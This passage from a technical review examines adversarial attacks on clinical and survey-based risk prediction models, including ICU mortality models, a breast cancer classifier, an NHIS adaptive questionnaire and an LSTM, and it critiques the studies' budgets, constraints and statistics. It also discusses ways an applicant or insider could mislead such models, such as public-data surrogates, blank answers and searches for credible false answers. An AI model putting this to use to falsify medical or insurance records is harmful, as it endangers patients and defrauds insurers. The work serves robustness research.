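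The models also don't flag the same number of patients. The random forest detected only 49.3% of deaths before any attack, and its higher score on a measure that penalises false alarms suggests it flags relatively few patients. Many of the patients whose deaths it detects may therefore have scores just above its threshold, where small edits can push them below it. A fairer comparison would first set every model's threshold to give the same number of false alarms.

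Suppose a hospital used TabPFNv2 on 1,000 patients, of whom 86 die. On unaltered records, the model would flag about 172 patients, including 61 who die and 111 who survive. If somebody attacked the records of all 86 who die, the model would flag about 26 of them and the same 111 survivors. The share of correct alerts would fall from 35% to 19%, which staff might eventually notice. If only one record were attacked, the missed death would look like an ordinary model error.

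Few attackers would have both the model's parameters and the table of past patients. Djilani and colleagues therefore also tested whether records altered to fool one model, the surrogate, would fool another. TabICL was the most effective surrogate against XGBoost, lowering its sensitivity from 80.4% to 56.7%. Direct access to XGBoost's predicted probabilities lowered it to 35.7%. Records altered to fool TabNet lowered the random forest's sensitivity to 11.9%, almost as far as a direct attack did (11.0%). No surrogate lowered STG's sensitivity below 70.1%.

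A foundation model is a convenient surrogate because the attacker can supply patient records without training anything. When the target was TabPFNv2, an attacker using the same model lowered its sensitivity to 30.8% with the target's full table, 36.9% with a tenth of it, and 35.4% with a different sample of 10,000 patients from the same source. The same limits on the attacker mattered more for TabICL, where sensitivity was 30.5% with the full table, 50.4% with a tenth of it, and 40.3% with different patients. So an outsider who steals some of a hospital's records doesn't need the exact table, but does need to know or guess which foundation model the hospital uses.

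### Breast cancer data and four measures of subtlety

*TabAttackBench*, a benchmark by He and colleagues, covers 11 datasets, including one medical dataset, Wisconsin breast cancer. It describes 569 tissue samples with 30 numerical fields each, and models predict whether a sample is cancerous. The benchmark uses 114 test samples to attack a logistic regression and three neural networks, with full access to the models' parameters.

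Besides the success rate, He and colleagues measure the share of fields changed, the straight-line distance from the original record, the share of altered records that are statistical outliers, and sensitivity. Sensitivity here is the sum of the changes, each divided by its field's standard deviation, so a change counts for more in a field that normally varies little. It is unrelated to sensitivity in detecting disease.

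The table gives results for the logistic regression and for FT-Transformer, the network that was hardest to fool. PGD can change each field by up to 30% of its range. DeepFool and the Carlini-Wagner attack look for the smallest change that changes the model's prediction, and the noise is random.

| Model | Change | Success rate | Fields changed | Distance | Outliers | Sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
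| Logistic regression | Random noise | 11.4% | 100% | 0.87 | 100% | 0.099 |
| Logistic regression | PGD | 100% | 99.8% | 1.40 | 100% | 0.074 |
| Logistic regression | Carlini-Wagner | 98.2% | 99.9% | 0.42 | 91.1% | 0.031 |
| Logistic regression | DeepFool | 100% | 93.6% | 0.32 | 88.6% | 0.023 |
| FT-Transformer | Random noise | 18.4% | 100% | 0.90 | 100% | 0.096 |
| FT-Transformer | PGD | 56.1% | 99.8% | 0.89 | 100% | 0.073 |
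| FT-Transformer | Carlini-Wagner | 53.5% | 99.9% | 0.46 | 67.2% | 0.040 |
| FT-Transformer | DeepFool | 35.1% | 92.3% | 0.74 | 92.5% | 0.061 |

DeepFool fooled the logistic regression on every sample while moving the records less than a quarter as far as PGD did, but even its altered records were mostly outliers. He et al. attribute the outliers to the data's tight clustering, which makes sense because the fields include the radius, perimeter and area of the same cell nuclei. The benchmark enforces no rules between fields, so an attack can raise a nucleus's radius while lowering its area.

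A realistic attacker would also struggle to edit these fields. Software calculates them from a microscope image, so the attacker would have to alter the image or intercept the values before they reach the model. The 100% success rate shows how a linear model behaves on 30 closely related measurements, but it is poor evidence of how vulnerable a cancer clinic would be to attack.

The attack success rates include samples that the model already misclassified before the attack. On a software-defect dataset in the same benchmark, the Carlini-Wagner attack did not change the records but had a success rate of 19.25%, equal to the logistic regression's ordinary error rate. The effect is small on the breast cancer data because, before any attack, the logistic regression misclassified only seven of the 114 samples and FT-Transformer misclassified three.

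FT-Transformer appears robust partly because the attacks on it were weak. BIM, which is PGD without the random start, fooled it on about 35% of samples at its best but on almost none at the largest budget. He et al. traced this drop to steps that were too long. When they shortened the steps and doubled their number, the success rate no longer fell. Running every attack on each sample and counting any success would probably give a higher success rate than the best single attack's 56.1%.

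The published sensitivity figures presumably use a different scaling from the printed formula. A field that runs from 0 to 1 has an SD of at most about 0.5, so by that formula PGD's changes to the logistic regression's records should give a total well above 10, not 0.074. The figures may still rank the attacks correctly, but they should not be read as numbers of SDs.

### Random noise and worst-case change

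The same benchmark shows that random changes to records affect models differently from deliberate ones. With random noise, the logistic regression misclassified 13 samples instead of 7, even though the noise moved records almost three times as far as DeepFool did. FT-Transformer misclassified 21 samples with noise, up from 3.

The logistic regression's result is about what we would expect from a linear score, where random noise must be roughly √k times as large as a worst-case change to have the same effect, with k the number of fields. With 30 fields, random noise with a length of 0.87 shifts the score about as much as a worst-case change of 0.16. DeepFool needed an average change of 0.32 to reach the decision boundary, so typical noise gets only halfway there and changes the prediction mainly for samples that started close to the boundary.

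Levene and Harris (2026), in *Robustness of neural networks to random noise perturbations of their inputs*, propose a way to measure this kind of robustness without access to the model's parameters. They add random noise to the test records many times and calculate the model's average error each time. A model is θ-robust if

P(average error ≤ θ) ≥ 1 − α

and they look for the smallest such θ. With α = 0.05, the average error stays at or below θ in 95% of the noisy repetitions. For classification, the error is a Brier score, which compares predicted probabilities with outcomes and runs from 0 (perfect) to 1 (completely wrong).

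The method was applied to the Wisconsin data and to 237 patients from a Cleveland heart disease dataset. Without noise, the two neural networks had Brier scores of 0.020 and 0.106 and accuracies of about 97% and 85%. The noise added to each field had a standard deviation between 0 and 1 times the field's own. In some runs, each value had only a 25%, 50% or 75% chance of changing, which is closer to real record-keeping, where most entries are correct.

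This measure and robust accuracy can disagree completely. Suppose noise barely moves most patients' predictions, but a small deliberate change would cancel one patient's alert. That patient has little effect on the average error, but the alert fails a worst-case test.

The noise is also simpler than most hospital errors. Levene and Harris round whole-number fields and leave categories unchanged, because changing a patient's sex, for example, would alter the meaning of the record. But clerks sometimes enter the wrong category, and 19 of the 28 inputs in the heart disease data are encoded categories. The noise is independent in each field, so related measurements can become inconsistent. Mixing up units would cause an error far outside the range of noise they tested.

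### A composite security score

Hospitals may want one number that tells them whether a model is safe to use. Eniolade (2026), in *Evaluating Frontier AI Agents as Autonomous Clinical Security Auditors*, uses such a number, the Security Posture Score, which runs from 0 to 100:

Score = 100 × (0.35 · G + 0.25 · M + 0.20 · C + 0.20 · B)

Each component runs from 0 to 1, and higher is better:

- G is resistance to a gradient attack, calculated as 1 minus the loss in AUROC. The auditor trains a logistic regression as a surrogate and uses it to run the fast gradient sign method.
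- M is resistance to membership inference, an attack that tries to tell whether a patient's record was in the training data. It is 1 if the attacker does no better than chance.
- C is calibration, calculated as 1 minus 12 times the average gap between predicted and observed risk, with a minimum of 0.
- B is resistance to a boundary attack. The auditor moves a record in steps of 0.05 towards the nearest record of the opposite class and counts the steps until the decision changes, up to 100. B is the average count divided by 100.

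The weights come from a companion preprint by Eniolade and are based on discussions with clinical informatics staff, compliance specialists and security researchers. Scores of 80 or more count as ready for use, and scores from 65 to 80 as conditionally acceptable. Eniolade takes the weights as given and calls for independent validation.

Some of the reference models predict cancer from the Wisconsin data, and the others predict death in hospital from eight fields in MIMIC-IV, a database of intensive-care stays. The developer recalibrated the two random forests and trained the XGBoost models partly on adversarial examples.

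| Data | Model | Gradient (G) | Membership (M) | Calibration (C) | Boundary (B) | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wisconsin | Logistic regression | 0.004 | 0.991 | 0.622 | 0.974 | 56.84 |
| Wisconsin | Random forest | 0.521 | 1.000 | 0.399 | 1.000 | 71.21 |
| Wisconsin | XGBoost | 1.000 | 0.983 | 0.544 | 0.999 | 90.41 |
| MIMIC-IV | Logistic regression | 0.767 | 0.965 | 0.000 | 0.232 | 55.60 |
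| MIMIC-IV | Random forest | 0.324 | 1.000 | 0.748 | 0.416 | 59.60 |
| MIMIC-IV | XGBoost | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.446 | 0.440 | 77.71 |

Only 55 of the 100 points concern altered inputs. The rest measure privacy and calibration, which matter to patients but don't show whether somebody can mislead the model. This changes the ranking on MIMIC-IV, where the random forest beats the logistic regression by four points because it is much better calibrated. If only G and B counted, with the same relative weights, the logistic regression would win 57 to 36. A model could fail the gradient test completely, get full marks on everything else and score 65, which is enough for conditional approval.

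Both XGBoost models score a perfect 1.000 on G, one of the robustness components, but Eniolade points out that this could mean either that they resist the attack or that the logistic regression was a poor guide to their weaknesses. The second explanation is a serious possibility because, in Rajhans and Khawarev's results on phishing data, XGBoost looked almost unaffected by one attack and collapsed under another. The genetic search that made XGBoost miss 56% of the deaths it had previously detected on WiDS would be a better test.

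The effect of a perturbation budget also depends on each field's units. Eniolade applies a budget of 0.15 to the Wisconsin fields without rescaling them. In that dataset, average nucleus area runs from about 144 to 2,501 and average smoothness from about 0.05 to 0.16, so a change of 0.15 is negligible for area but larger than the entire range of smoothness.

The boundary walk on the Wisconsin data probably has the opposite problem. A hundred steps of 0.05 cover a distance of only 5, while area alone can differ by hundreds. This would explain why all three Wisconsin models score at least 0.974 for B, even though the gradient attack almost completely reversed the ranking of patients by one of them, a logistic regression. On MIMIC-IV, where the fields are in standard deviations, B ranges from 0.232 to 0.440.

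The gradient attack on MIMIC-IV has a budget of 0.05 SD, or about 1 mmHg of systolic pressure if the SD is 20 mmHg. It lowered the random forest's AUROC by 0.676, a surprisingly large drop for such a small change. The audit calculates AUROC on only 100 patients. If ten of them died, the standard error of an AUROC near 0.8 would be about 0.09, so chance could explain some of the drop but not most of it.

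Eniolade specifies no plausibility constraints for the attacks. The gradient method changes every field with a non-zero weight, so it would normally change a patient's age and sex along with their heart rate.

### AI agents as auditors

Eniolade's main experiment tested whether AI agents could do this audit without human help. In June 2026, three language models each tried to audit each of the six reference models three times, for 54 runs in total. In each run, the agent received the trained model, the patient data, the score's formula and pseudocode for each test. It had to write and run its own code within 40 commands and submit the results in a file.

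Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 and OpenAI's GPT-4.1 each got full marks on all 18 of their runs. The older GPT-4o got full marks on 11 of 18. Its failures included sessions that ended before it had written a file, an empty file and an arithmetic error in the weighted sum. All 54 runs cost about $47 in total.

To earn full marks, an agent needed a total within 5 points of Eniolade's reference score and every component within 0.10 of its reference value. The experiment therefore tested whether an agent can reproduce a specified audit, not whether the audit finds a model's real weaknesses. An agent that noticed the problem with units and rescaled the Wisconsin fields would probably have lost marks. Claude's totals were identical across repeated runs partly because it happened to choose the same random seed as the reference solution.

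The result is still useful to hospitals. Many have nobody who can program these tests, and two models that are no longer the most capable programmed them for less than a dollar a run. Choosing the tests is therefore harder than programming them. An agent could also run CAA with a hospital's own list of editable fields and rules. A better experiment would give the agent a threat model and grade it on the strongest valid attack it found.

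### How far the results can be compared

The success rates in these studies are not directly comparable. The WiDS figures cover only patients who died, while the Wisconsin figures cover all patients. If both studies scaled fields from 0 to 1, PGD also moved the Wisconsin records 1.8 to 2.8 times as far as the WiDS budget allows, depending on the model, and the Wisconsin records have less than a sixth as many fields to spread the change over. Only the WiDS attacks enforced rules between fields, so they are the best available guide to attacks on single-row hospital records, although they assume far more access than a nurse or a patient has.

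| Study and data | Models | Access | Budget | Constraints enforced | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simonetto and colleagues, WiDS | Five neural networks | Parameters | Distance of 0.5 | Types, ranges, fixed fields, 30 linear rules | Deaths detected fall from 72–80% to 5–64% |
| Djilani and colleagues, WiDS | XGBoost, random forest | Predicted probabilities | Distance of 0.5 | Same types of rule, 31 linear | 80.4% to 35.7%; 49.3% to 11.0% |
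| Djilani and colleagues, WiDS | TabPFNv2, TabICL | Parameters and table of past patients | Distance of 0.5 | Same types of rule, 31 linear | 70.7% to 30.8%; 75.5% to 30.5% |
| He and colleagues, Wisconsin | Logistic regression, three neural networks | Parameters | 30% of each field's range (PGD) | None between fields | Success rate of 56–100% |
| Eniolade, Wisconsin | Logistic regression, random forest, XGBoost | Training data for a surrogate | 0.15 in original units | None specified | AUROC falls by 0.996, 0.479 and 0 |
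| Eniolade, MIMIC-IV | Logistic regression, random forest, XGBoost | Training data for a surrogate | 0.05 SD per field | None specified | AUROC falls by 0.233, 0.676 and 0 |

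## Results on national health survey data

National health surveys record many of the same facts as hospitals, but most are self-reported. The US National Health Interview Survey (NHIS) questions a sample of households every year. The Behavioral Risk Factor Surveillance System (BRFSS) interviews more than 400,000 US adults a year by telephone, according to *Integrating Probabilistic Trees and Causal Networks for Clinical and Epidemiological Data* (2025). The National Health and Nutrition Examination Survey (NHANES) also includes physical examinations and laboratory tests.

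Researchers often train prediction models on national health surveys but have rarely attacked those models. The one clear example is *Adversarial Attacks on Reinforcement Learning-based Medical Questionnaire Systems* (Liu, 2025), which attacks a model that predicts death within four years from NHIS answers. Nobody seems to have published a comparable attack on a model trained on NHANES, BRFSS or Korea's KNHANES.

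### When a respondent becomes an attacker

NHIS respondents have nothing to gain or lose from a model trained on their answers years later, because the public files omit their names and nobody's treatment or insurance depends on what they said. *Development and evaluation of machine learning models for diabetes risk prediction* (Mokhtar and Abbass, 2026) presents survey-based models as a tool for monitoring whole populations, where one false answer hardly matters.

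A respondent can become an attacker when a clinic, an app or an insurer asks the survey's questions and acts on the model's score. A life-insurance applicant wants a low predicted risk of death, while a patient who wants an early appointment may prefer a high one. Survey respondents had little reason to lie, so the training data don't show how people answer when they stand to gain from a particular score.

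Unlike most hospital patients, these attackers control almost every field, although they can only replace one whole answer with another. They can guess without an algorithm that denying a heart attack lowers their score. NHANES also includes laboratory values, and a model that uses them gives attackers less control, because an applicant can lie about smoking but not about the cholesterol in a blood sample.

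Applicants may also be able to manipulate a prediction by leaving a question blank. Shaham, Zahavy and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to Ask Medical Questions using Reinforcement Learning*, designed the model that Liu attacked. They replaced missing numbers with the median and treated a missing category as one more possible answer. If an insurer's app did the same, an applicant with a very high BMI could leave their weight blank and be assigned the median BMI without saying anything false.

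### Surrogates from public data

Anyone can download the NHIS answers and the linked death records. Shaham and colleagues published their code and described each step of preparing the data. An attacker could therefore train a close copy of a model built this way without stealing records or querying the real model.

Liu assumes that attackers know the model's parameters but not its full training data, because medical datasets are often restricted. With a survey-trained model, attackers are more likely to know the training data, which are public, than the parameters, which the company running the model may keep secret.

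A copy of the model would have somewhat different parameters, so records altered to fool it might not fool the original. Liu didn't test this, and only 15 of the 53 studies that Dyrmishi and colleagues reviewed tested whether attacks transfer between models. Djilani and colleagues tested this on loan applications, with mixed results. Records altered to fool RLN, one of the neural networks from the intensive-care tests, lowered XGBoost's accuracy from 67.9% to 11.8%, but STG's only from 66.0% to 63.7%. Records altered to fool STG lowered XGBoost's accuracy only to 58.5%.

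An attacker with public data can train several kinds of surrogate model and look for survey answers that all of them misclassify. If an insurer retrained the model on its own customers' data, the model would be harder to copy, because the survey would only approximate the training data.

### A questionnaire that chooses its questions

The model combines two neural networks, an agent that chooses the next question and a guesser that estimates the risk of death from the answers so far. The questionnaire starts with the person's age, sex and race. After each answer, the agent either picks another question or stops and requests a prediction. During training, the agent receives a reward equal to the probability that the guesser assigns to the correct outcome, so it learns to pick questions that improve the guesser's prediction.

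In one of Shaham and colleagues' examples, a 60-year-old man reports a liver condition in answer to the first question. He then answers questions about his general health, work and home care, and the final output is 0.758. A 61-year-old woman without a liver condition gets different follow-up questions and an output of 0.133. A false first answer can therefore change both the prediction and the questions that follow.

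These outputs are not risks. Fewer than 5% of respondents died within four years, so Shaham and colleagues drew people who died and people who survived equally often during training. If the model is otherwise well calibrated, an output q corresponds to a real risk p given by

p / (1 − p) = [q / (1 − q)] · [π / (1 − π)]

where π is the death rate in the population. With a death rate of 4.5%, the man's 0.758 means a risk of about 13%. An output of 0.5, the usual cut-off, means a risk of 4.5%.

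This low threshold probably explains why Liu's version of the model is less accurate (89%) than a model that always predicted survival (95.5%). Accuracy is a poor measure of the model's usefulness, since always predicting survival would detect no deaths, and the model's AUROC is 0.86. If the model detects 60% of deaths, for example, an accuracy of 89% means that it flags about 12% of respondents, and about 23% of those flagged die within four years.

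### Liu's results

Liu used 182,630 records from 2005 to 2011, training the model on the first five years and running the attacks on records from the last two. The input has 50 fields, and the questionnaire asks at most eight questions. Liu ran six white-box attacks, each with seven budgets, on 1,000 randomly chosen respondents whom the model had classified correctly.

| Attack | Success at the smallest budget (0.1) | Average over seven budgets | Success at the largest budget (2.0) |
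|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM (fast gradient sign method) | 18.36% | 33.06% | 57.35% |
| BIM (PGD without a random start) | 21.84% | 40.16% | 66.64% |
| PGD | 23.20% | 44.63% | 71.76% |
| DeepFool | 27.90% | 48.80% | 79.10% |
| Carlini-Wagner | 27.76% | 53.89% | 85.16% |
| AutoAttack, a combination of several attacks | 36.52% | 64.70% | 91.09% |

Liu ran most of the attacks with two or three software libraries. The figures for the smallest budget are the lowest from any library, and those for the largest budget are the highest.

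The averages are a poor measure of vulnerability to a realistic attack. Every field runs from −1 to 1, so a per-field budget of 2.0 allows any answer to be changed to any other, such as an age from 18 to 85. Liu concedes that a clinic would probably notice such changes and includes them as extreme cases, but this budget counts as much in the average as the smallest one. Liu also uses these averages to argue that models of tabular medical data are more vulnerable than medical image models, but testing more small budgets would have lowered every average.

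An appendix supports the budget of 2.0 with examples of plausible changes, such as raising an age from 45 to 55 or a BMI from 26 to 33.5. These changes are only 0.3 and 0.5 on the model's scale, and even they seem generous, since a person's age is rarely uncertain by ten years.

The results at the smallest budget, 0.1, look more worrying. This budget allows an age to change by 3.4 years or a BMI by 1.5. If the 1,000 respondents are typical and those the model already misclassifies stay misclassified, AutoAttack would cut accuracy across all respondents from 89% to about 56%.

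Yes/no answers are coded as −1 and 1, so changing one takes a budget of 2.0. The same budget of 0.1 can move an answer only 5% of the way from "no" to "yes", which is not a valid response. Of the listed fields, only age, BMI, days spent in bed and frequency of vigorous exercise appear to be ordinary numbers. Liu does not describe converting partial answers back to valid ones, so many of the successful attacks probably depend on answers that nobody could give.

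Silva and colleagues' testing tool checks for this problem by treating a record as invalid unless each categorical question has exactly one active option. That rule would need a small change here because Liu's fields include four of the five possible ratings of general health but omit "good", so a respondent who chose that rating correctly has no active option.

### The direction of the attack

Liu's success rates mostly measure how often an attack makes the model predict death for someone who survived. Only 4.5% of respondents died, and the model classified 89% of all respondents correctly, so at most about 50 of the 1,000 attacked records can belong to people who died. Even if AutoAttack changed all 50 of those predictions to survival at the smallest budget, at least 31 percentage points of its 36.5% success rate would come from survivors.

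A patient who exaggerates symptoms to get an appointment wants the model to predict high risk, while an insurance applicant wants it to predict low risk. The intensive-care tests in the previous section counted only deaths that the attack caused the model to miss, so their figures and Liu's describe nearly opposite attacks. Liu doesn't report separate results for attacks that raise predicted risk and attacks that lower it.

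Liu also suggests that false answers could lead the questionnaire to skip important questions. This is the most distinctive risk of an adaptive questionnaire, but the published results measure only whether the final prediction changed. The attack changes the answers while keeping the questions fixed. In real use, the man in the example would face new questions as soon as he denied his liver condition, and he might have to answer those falsely too.

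### Weak searches and puzzling numbers

DeepFool limits the straight-line distance between the original and altered records to 0.1, while BIM lets each field change by up to 0.1. Any altered record within DeepFool's limit is therefore also within BIM's, so a thorough BIM search would succeed at least as often. But BIM succeeded on 21.84% of records and DeepFool on 27.90%, so BIM must have missed some adversarial examples, unless Liu applied the DeepFool limit more loosely.

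The result at the largest budget suggests the same weakness. When every field can take any value, an attack can copy the answers of someone the model puts in the other class, so a thorough search should succeed nearly 100% of the time. AutoAttack's 91.09% therefore probably measures the quality of the search more than the robustness of the model. It is also unclear which methods AutoAttack included, because the main text lists the four in the standard version, but an appendix describes a combination of FGSM, PGD and Carlini-Wagner.

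Other figures don't fit the described experiment. A success rate of 18.36% among 1,000 people would be 183.6 people, so the published rates may be averages of repeated runs or use a different denominator. The distances are also surprisingly small. FGSM normally changes every available field by the full budget, and the seven budgets average 0.89, so changing seven fields would give an average distance of about 2.3. Liu reports 0.905, about what changing a single field would give. Repairs or the limits of the scale may have cancelled most of the changes.

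Liu concludes that the choice of software library affects an attack's success, reporting average success rates of 48.5% for the ART library, 43.8% for Foolbox and 40.6% for custom code. Most of this difference comes from which attacks each one ran. Judging by the number of runs, only ART ran AutoAttack, and the custom code ran neither AutoAttack nor Carlini-Wagner. If all three had performed equally well on every attack, their averages would still have been about 47.5%, 44.1% and 41.7%.

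### The 247 medical rules

Liu's rule system is more ambitious than most, with 247 rules covering physiological limits, correlations, conditional relations, consistency over time and demographic validity. When an altered record breaks a rule, a solver searches for the nearest record that satisfies every rule.

The paper's headline claim is a 97.6% success rate in generating clinically plausible samples, meaning that 41 of the 42 combinations of attack and budget passed the first check, on physiological limits. Only 35 passed the check on correlations, and 40 satisfied every rule after repairs. Each combination covers 1,000 respondents, and Liu doesn't say how many had to pass for the combination to count, so the share of believable records could be higher or much lower than 97.6%.

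Some rules reject records that real patients could have. The upper limit for systolic blood pressure is 140 mmHg for people under 60, 150 for those aged 60 to 79, and 160 from age 80. These numbers resemble treatment targets more than physiological limits. A pressure of 155 is ordinary for a 45-year-old with untreated hypertension, but the record would be rejected as impossible. One of Liu's own examples of a plausible change, an increase from 120 to 144, breaks the rule for anyone under 60.

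The blood-pressure rule probably had no effect on the results, because the 50 fields don't include blood pressure. They also don't include glucose, which another rule requires to be high in people with diabetes. A third rule says that pregnant respondents must be women aged 15 to 50, but the only pregnancy field seems to mark a missing answer, so it can't identify anyone as pregnant. Liu says that all the checks were applied to these 50 fields but doesn't say how many of the 247 rules could work with them.

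The correlation rule has a different problem. It requires the correlation between two fields to stay close to its expected value:

|ρ(xᵢ, xⱼ) − expected ρ| < τ

A correlation describes a group of records, so checking it can easily miss individual records that are impossible. Suppose two fields have a correlation of 0.90 across 1,000 people, and an attack reverses one of them in 20 records, so that high values become equally low ones. The correlation falls only to about 0.86, although all 20 records may be impossible.

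Consistency over time is also hard to check because NHIS interviews each respondent once. In Liu's example, a 25-year-old's BMI changes from 35 to 18, which the system treats as implausible weight loss and corrects to 22.5. But an insurer would see only the altered answer, and a 25-year-old with a BMI of 18 is only slightly underweight. The rule in effect limits the size of the change, so it belongs in the perturbation budget.

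### Other studies that mention robustness

There is less evidence on adversarial robustness in survey data than there appears to be, because "robustness" has several meanings. *A scoping review of robustness concepts for machine learning in healthcare* found eight, including resistance to adversarial attacks, to missing data, and to changes in the patient population.

*Leakage-Safe Precision-Aware Dual-Branch FT-Transformer for Population-Scale Heart Disease Risk Prediction* evaluates the robustness of a heart-disease model developed on BRFSS by testing the approach on NHANES (initially 15,560 participants and 282 variables). This tests whether the approach works on a different survey, not whether it resists adversarial inputs. *Benchmarking Distribution Shift in Tabular Data with TableShift* (2023), which cites four years of BRFSS data, also concerns differences between training and test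 populations.

The closest study with actual attacks is *Sex-Stratified Machine Learning for the Prediction of Post-COVID Condition*. Its data came from 1,006 former hospital patients interviewed six months after discharge, not a national sample. It used FGSM with a budget of 0.1 and PGD with a budget of 0.3. The study presents these attacks as a model of laboratory noise, but both methods search for the worst case rather than typical noise. The PGD attack took only 20 steps of 0.01, so unless it began at a random point, it could use at most 0.2 of its budget.

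### What a better experiment would look like

A useful experiment would start with a particular person filling out a particular form. For an insurance applicant, it would attack the records of people who died and whom the model had correctly flagged, then report how many of them the model missed after the attack. Liu's test years should contain about 2,700 deaths, which is enough for this test. For a patient who wants faster treatment, it would attack the records of people the model had rated as low risk.

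The experiment would also allow changes only to answers the person could credibly falsify. The table gives rough judgements of which answers these are for some of Liu's fields. A real study should check these judgements with insurers and clinicians.

| Answer | On an insurer's form | In a clinic |
|---|---|---|
| General health, days spent in bed | Almost impossible to disprove | Almost impossible to disprove |
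| Ever smoked 100 cigarettes | Easy to deny, though a test may detect recent smoking | Easy to deny unless earlier notes mention it |
| Diabetes, cancer or a heart attack | Risky to deny if the insurer can obtain medical records | Hard to deny or invent, because the clinic has the patient's record |
| Difficulty walking a quarter of a mile | Easy to change | Staff may see the patient walk |
| BMI | Easy to understate until a medical examination | Staff can measure it |
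| Age and sex | Identity documents show them | The patient's record shows them |

A computer can try every possible set of answers to such a short questionnaire, so gradients aren't necessary. Eight yes/no questions allow at most 256 sequences of answers for a person of a given age, sex and race, even if each answer changes the next question. The search can keep the person's true answers wherever they would have no reason or ability to lie. Numerical questions add more possibilities, but the search is still small. Unlike Liu's attacks, it could show that no successful set of credible lies exists. It could also find the smallest number of lies that works, which is much easier to interpret than a distance of 0.1.

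The questionnaire is a better source of rules for altering records than a medical textbook. NHIS asks some questions only after a particular answer to an earlier one, so the earlier answer determines whether the later field should be blank. Many answers also appear in pairs of fields, such as "limited in any way" and "not limited in any way", which must change together. Researchers should check how many unaltered records satisfy all the rules.

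To test surrogates, researchers could train the target model on some survey years and several surrogate models on others. They would search for false answers using only the surrogates, then enter those answers into the target once, to imitate an applicant who prepares at home and submits a single form.

Finally, the results should account for how the survey chose its respondents. NHIS doesn't sample everyone at the same rate, so each respondent has a weight wᵢ, roughly the number of people they represent. If sᵢ is 1 when the attack on respondent i succeeds and 0 when it fails, the success rate for the population is

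Σ wᵢsᵢ / Σ wᵢ

Liu gives a margin of error of 3.1 percentage points, the figure for a simple random sample of 1,000, and doesn't mention weighting the attacked records. Weighting can change the estimated success rate. If 400 respondents each represent 500 people and 600 others each represent 2,000, an attack that succeeds on half of the first group and a fifth of the second has an unweighted success rate of 32% but a population rate of 24%. Unequal weights also make the estimate less certain. In this example, the effective sample size, (Σ wᵢ)² / Σ wᵢ², is 784 instead of 1,000. NHIS samples people in clusters by area, which can widen the margin of error further.

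National weights are appropriate for claims about the US population. An insurer's applicants may be younger and healthier than that population, so a test of the insurer's model should weight survey respondents to match those applicants.

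## Results on patient histories over time

Many hospital models take a sequence of hourly measurements or past visits as input instead of a single row. An attacker then has to choose what to change and at which point in the sequence, and the altered entry has to be consistent with the entries before and after it. In a coded history, the smallest edit adds, removes or replaces a whole code.

### Hourly measurements in intensive care

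*Identify Susceptible Locations in Medical Records via Adversarial Attacks* (Sun, Tang and colleagues, 2018) attacks a model that predicts death in hospital. It uses 37,559 records from MIMIC-III, an older release of the MIMIC intensive-care database. Each record is a grid of 48 hours by 19 variables (six vital signs and 13 laboratory tests), or 912 entries. The model is an LSTM, a neural network that processes the hours in order and carries forward a summary of earlier hours.

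The LSTM had an AUROC of 0.909. It detected 81% of deaths, but 59% of the patients it flagged survived. Sun and colleagues trained it on equal numbers of deaths and survivals, although only 11.1% of patients died. So, as with the survey questionnaire, a prediction of death means only that the patient's risk was above about 11%, if the model is otherwise well calibrated.

The attack looks for an altered grid X̃ that minimises

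max{ Z_y(X̃) − Z_ỹ(X̃), −κ } + λ‖X̃ − X‖₁

X is the original grid, Z_y is the model's score for its current prediction, and Z_ỹ is its score for the prediction the attacker wants. The first term shrinks as Z_ỹ rises toward Z_y. With κ at its usual value of 0, it stops shrinking once Z_ỹ exceeds Z_y. The second term is λ times the sum of the absolute sizes of all the changes. At each step the attack also sets changes smaller than λ to zero, so a larger λ gives fewer but bigger changes.

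Sun and colleagues wanted few changes because many at once could amount to a new disease. Their example is a patient who suddenly develops both hypertension and heart failure.

The attacks targeted only patients whom the model had classified correctly. For more than half of those predicted to survive, the attacks could change the prediction to death by altering about 3% of the grid (about 27 of 912 entries), with no entry moving by more than 0.15 of its scaled range. Changing a prediction from death to survival, which is more dangerous for patients, was harder. The WiDS attacks on single-row records tested only this direction.

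The 3% is probably not the smallest number of entries that would work. Sun and colleagues ran the attack with several values of λ and kept the altered grid with the lowest score on

D = √(m² + 2p²)

where m is the largest change to any entry and p is the share of entries changed. They doubled the weight on p² to favour sparse attacks, but p is so small that it hardly matters. A grid with 27 entries changed by up to 0.15 has a D of 0.156, and one with only nine entries changed by up to 0.16 has a D of 0.161. The formula prefers the first, but anyone who has to falsify results by hand would prefer the second.

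The attack mostly changed measurements from recent hours, which have the most influence on an LSTM's final output. It relied most on sodium, carbon dioxide in arterial blood (PaCO₂) and bicarbonate to create false alarms, and on creatinine, sodium and lactate to hide deaths. Systolic blood pressure ranked 17th of the 19 variables for false alarms and tenth for hiding deaths, so a nurse who falsified it would probably have less influence here than in the worked example.

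Sun and colleagues rank variables by multiplying the share of patients in whom the attack changed the variable by the largest change it made in any patient, so one unusual patient can raise a variable's rank. A variable that flips predictions after a tiny change also scores lower than one that needs a large change, which is the reverse of what "susceptible" suggests.

### From a scaled grid to a real laboratory result

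The practical size of 0.15 depends on how Sun and colleagues scaled the data. Before scaling, they replaced any value more than 1.5 interquartile ranges outside the middle half of the data, so the scaled range of each variable covers at most four interquartile ranges.

Sun and colleagues don't publish the actual ranges, but suppose the middle half of sodium readings runs from 136 to 141 mmol/L. Values below 128.5 or above 148.5 would then count as outliers, leaving a range of 20 mmol/L. A change of 0.15 would be 3 mmol/L, such as from 134 to 137. Few clinicians would question that change in a single result. But the same cleaning step would have removed a genuine sodium of 120, so the model's data would have lacked some of the most abnormal results from the sickest patients.

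A bigger problem is that many entries in the grid are not measurements. Laboratories test sodium only a few times in 48 hours, so Sun and colleagues filled the empty hours with the patient's own average. A patient might have four sodium results and 44 filled-in values. The attack can change only one of those filled-in values, but nobody could do that in a hospital because there is no result to falsify.

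A real attacker would change one of the four results. Raising it by 3 mmol/L raises the average by 0.75 mmol/L, along with every hour filled in with that average. One false result therefore changes 45 entries, or 4.9% of the grid, more than the 3% that the attack changes. The published percentage is a poor measure of how many results someone would have to falsify. A more realistic test would change the original results and then fill the gaps again.

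Sun and colleagues also say that they did not enforce strict constraints. This matters for blood gases, because three of the 19 variables obey a chemical equation:

pH = 6.1 + log₁₀( bicarbonate / (0.03 × PaCO₂) )

With a bicarbonate of 24 mmol/L and a PaCO₂ of 40 mmHg, the pH is 7.40. If an attack raises only the PaCO₂, to 46 mmHg, the record still shows a pH of 7.40 when it should be 7.34. Anyone who reads blood gases regularly might notice the inconsistency. PaCO₂ and bicarbonate were among the three variables the attack changed most often to create false alarms, so many of the altered records probably have this fault.

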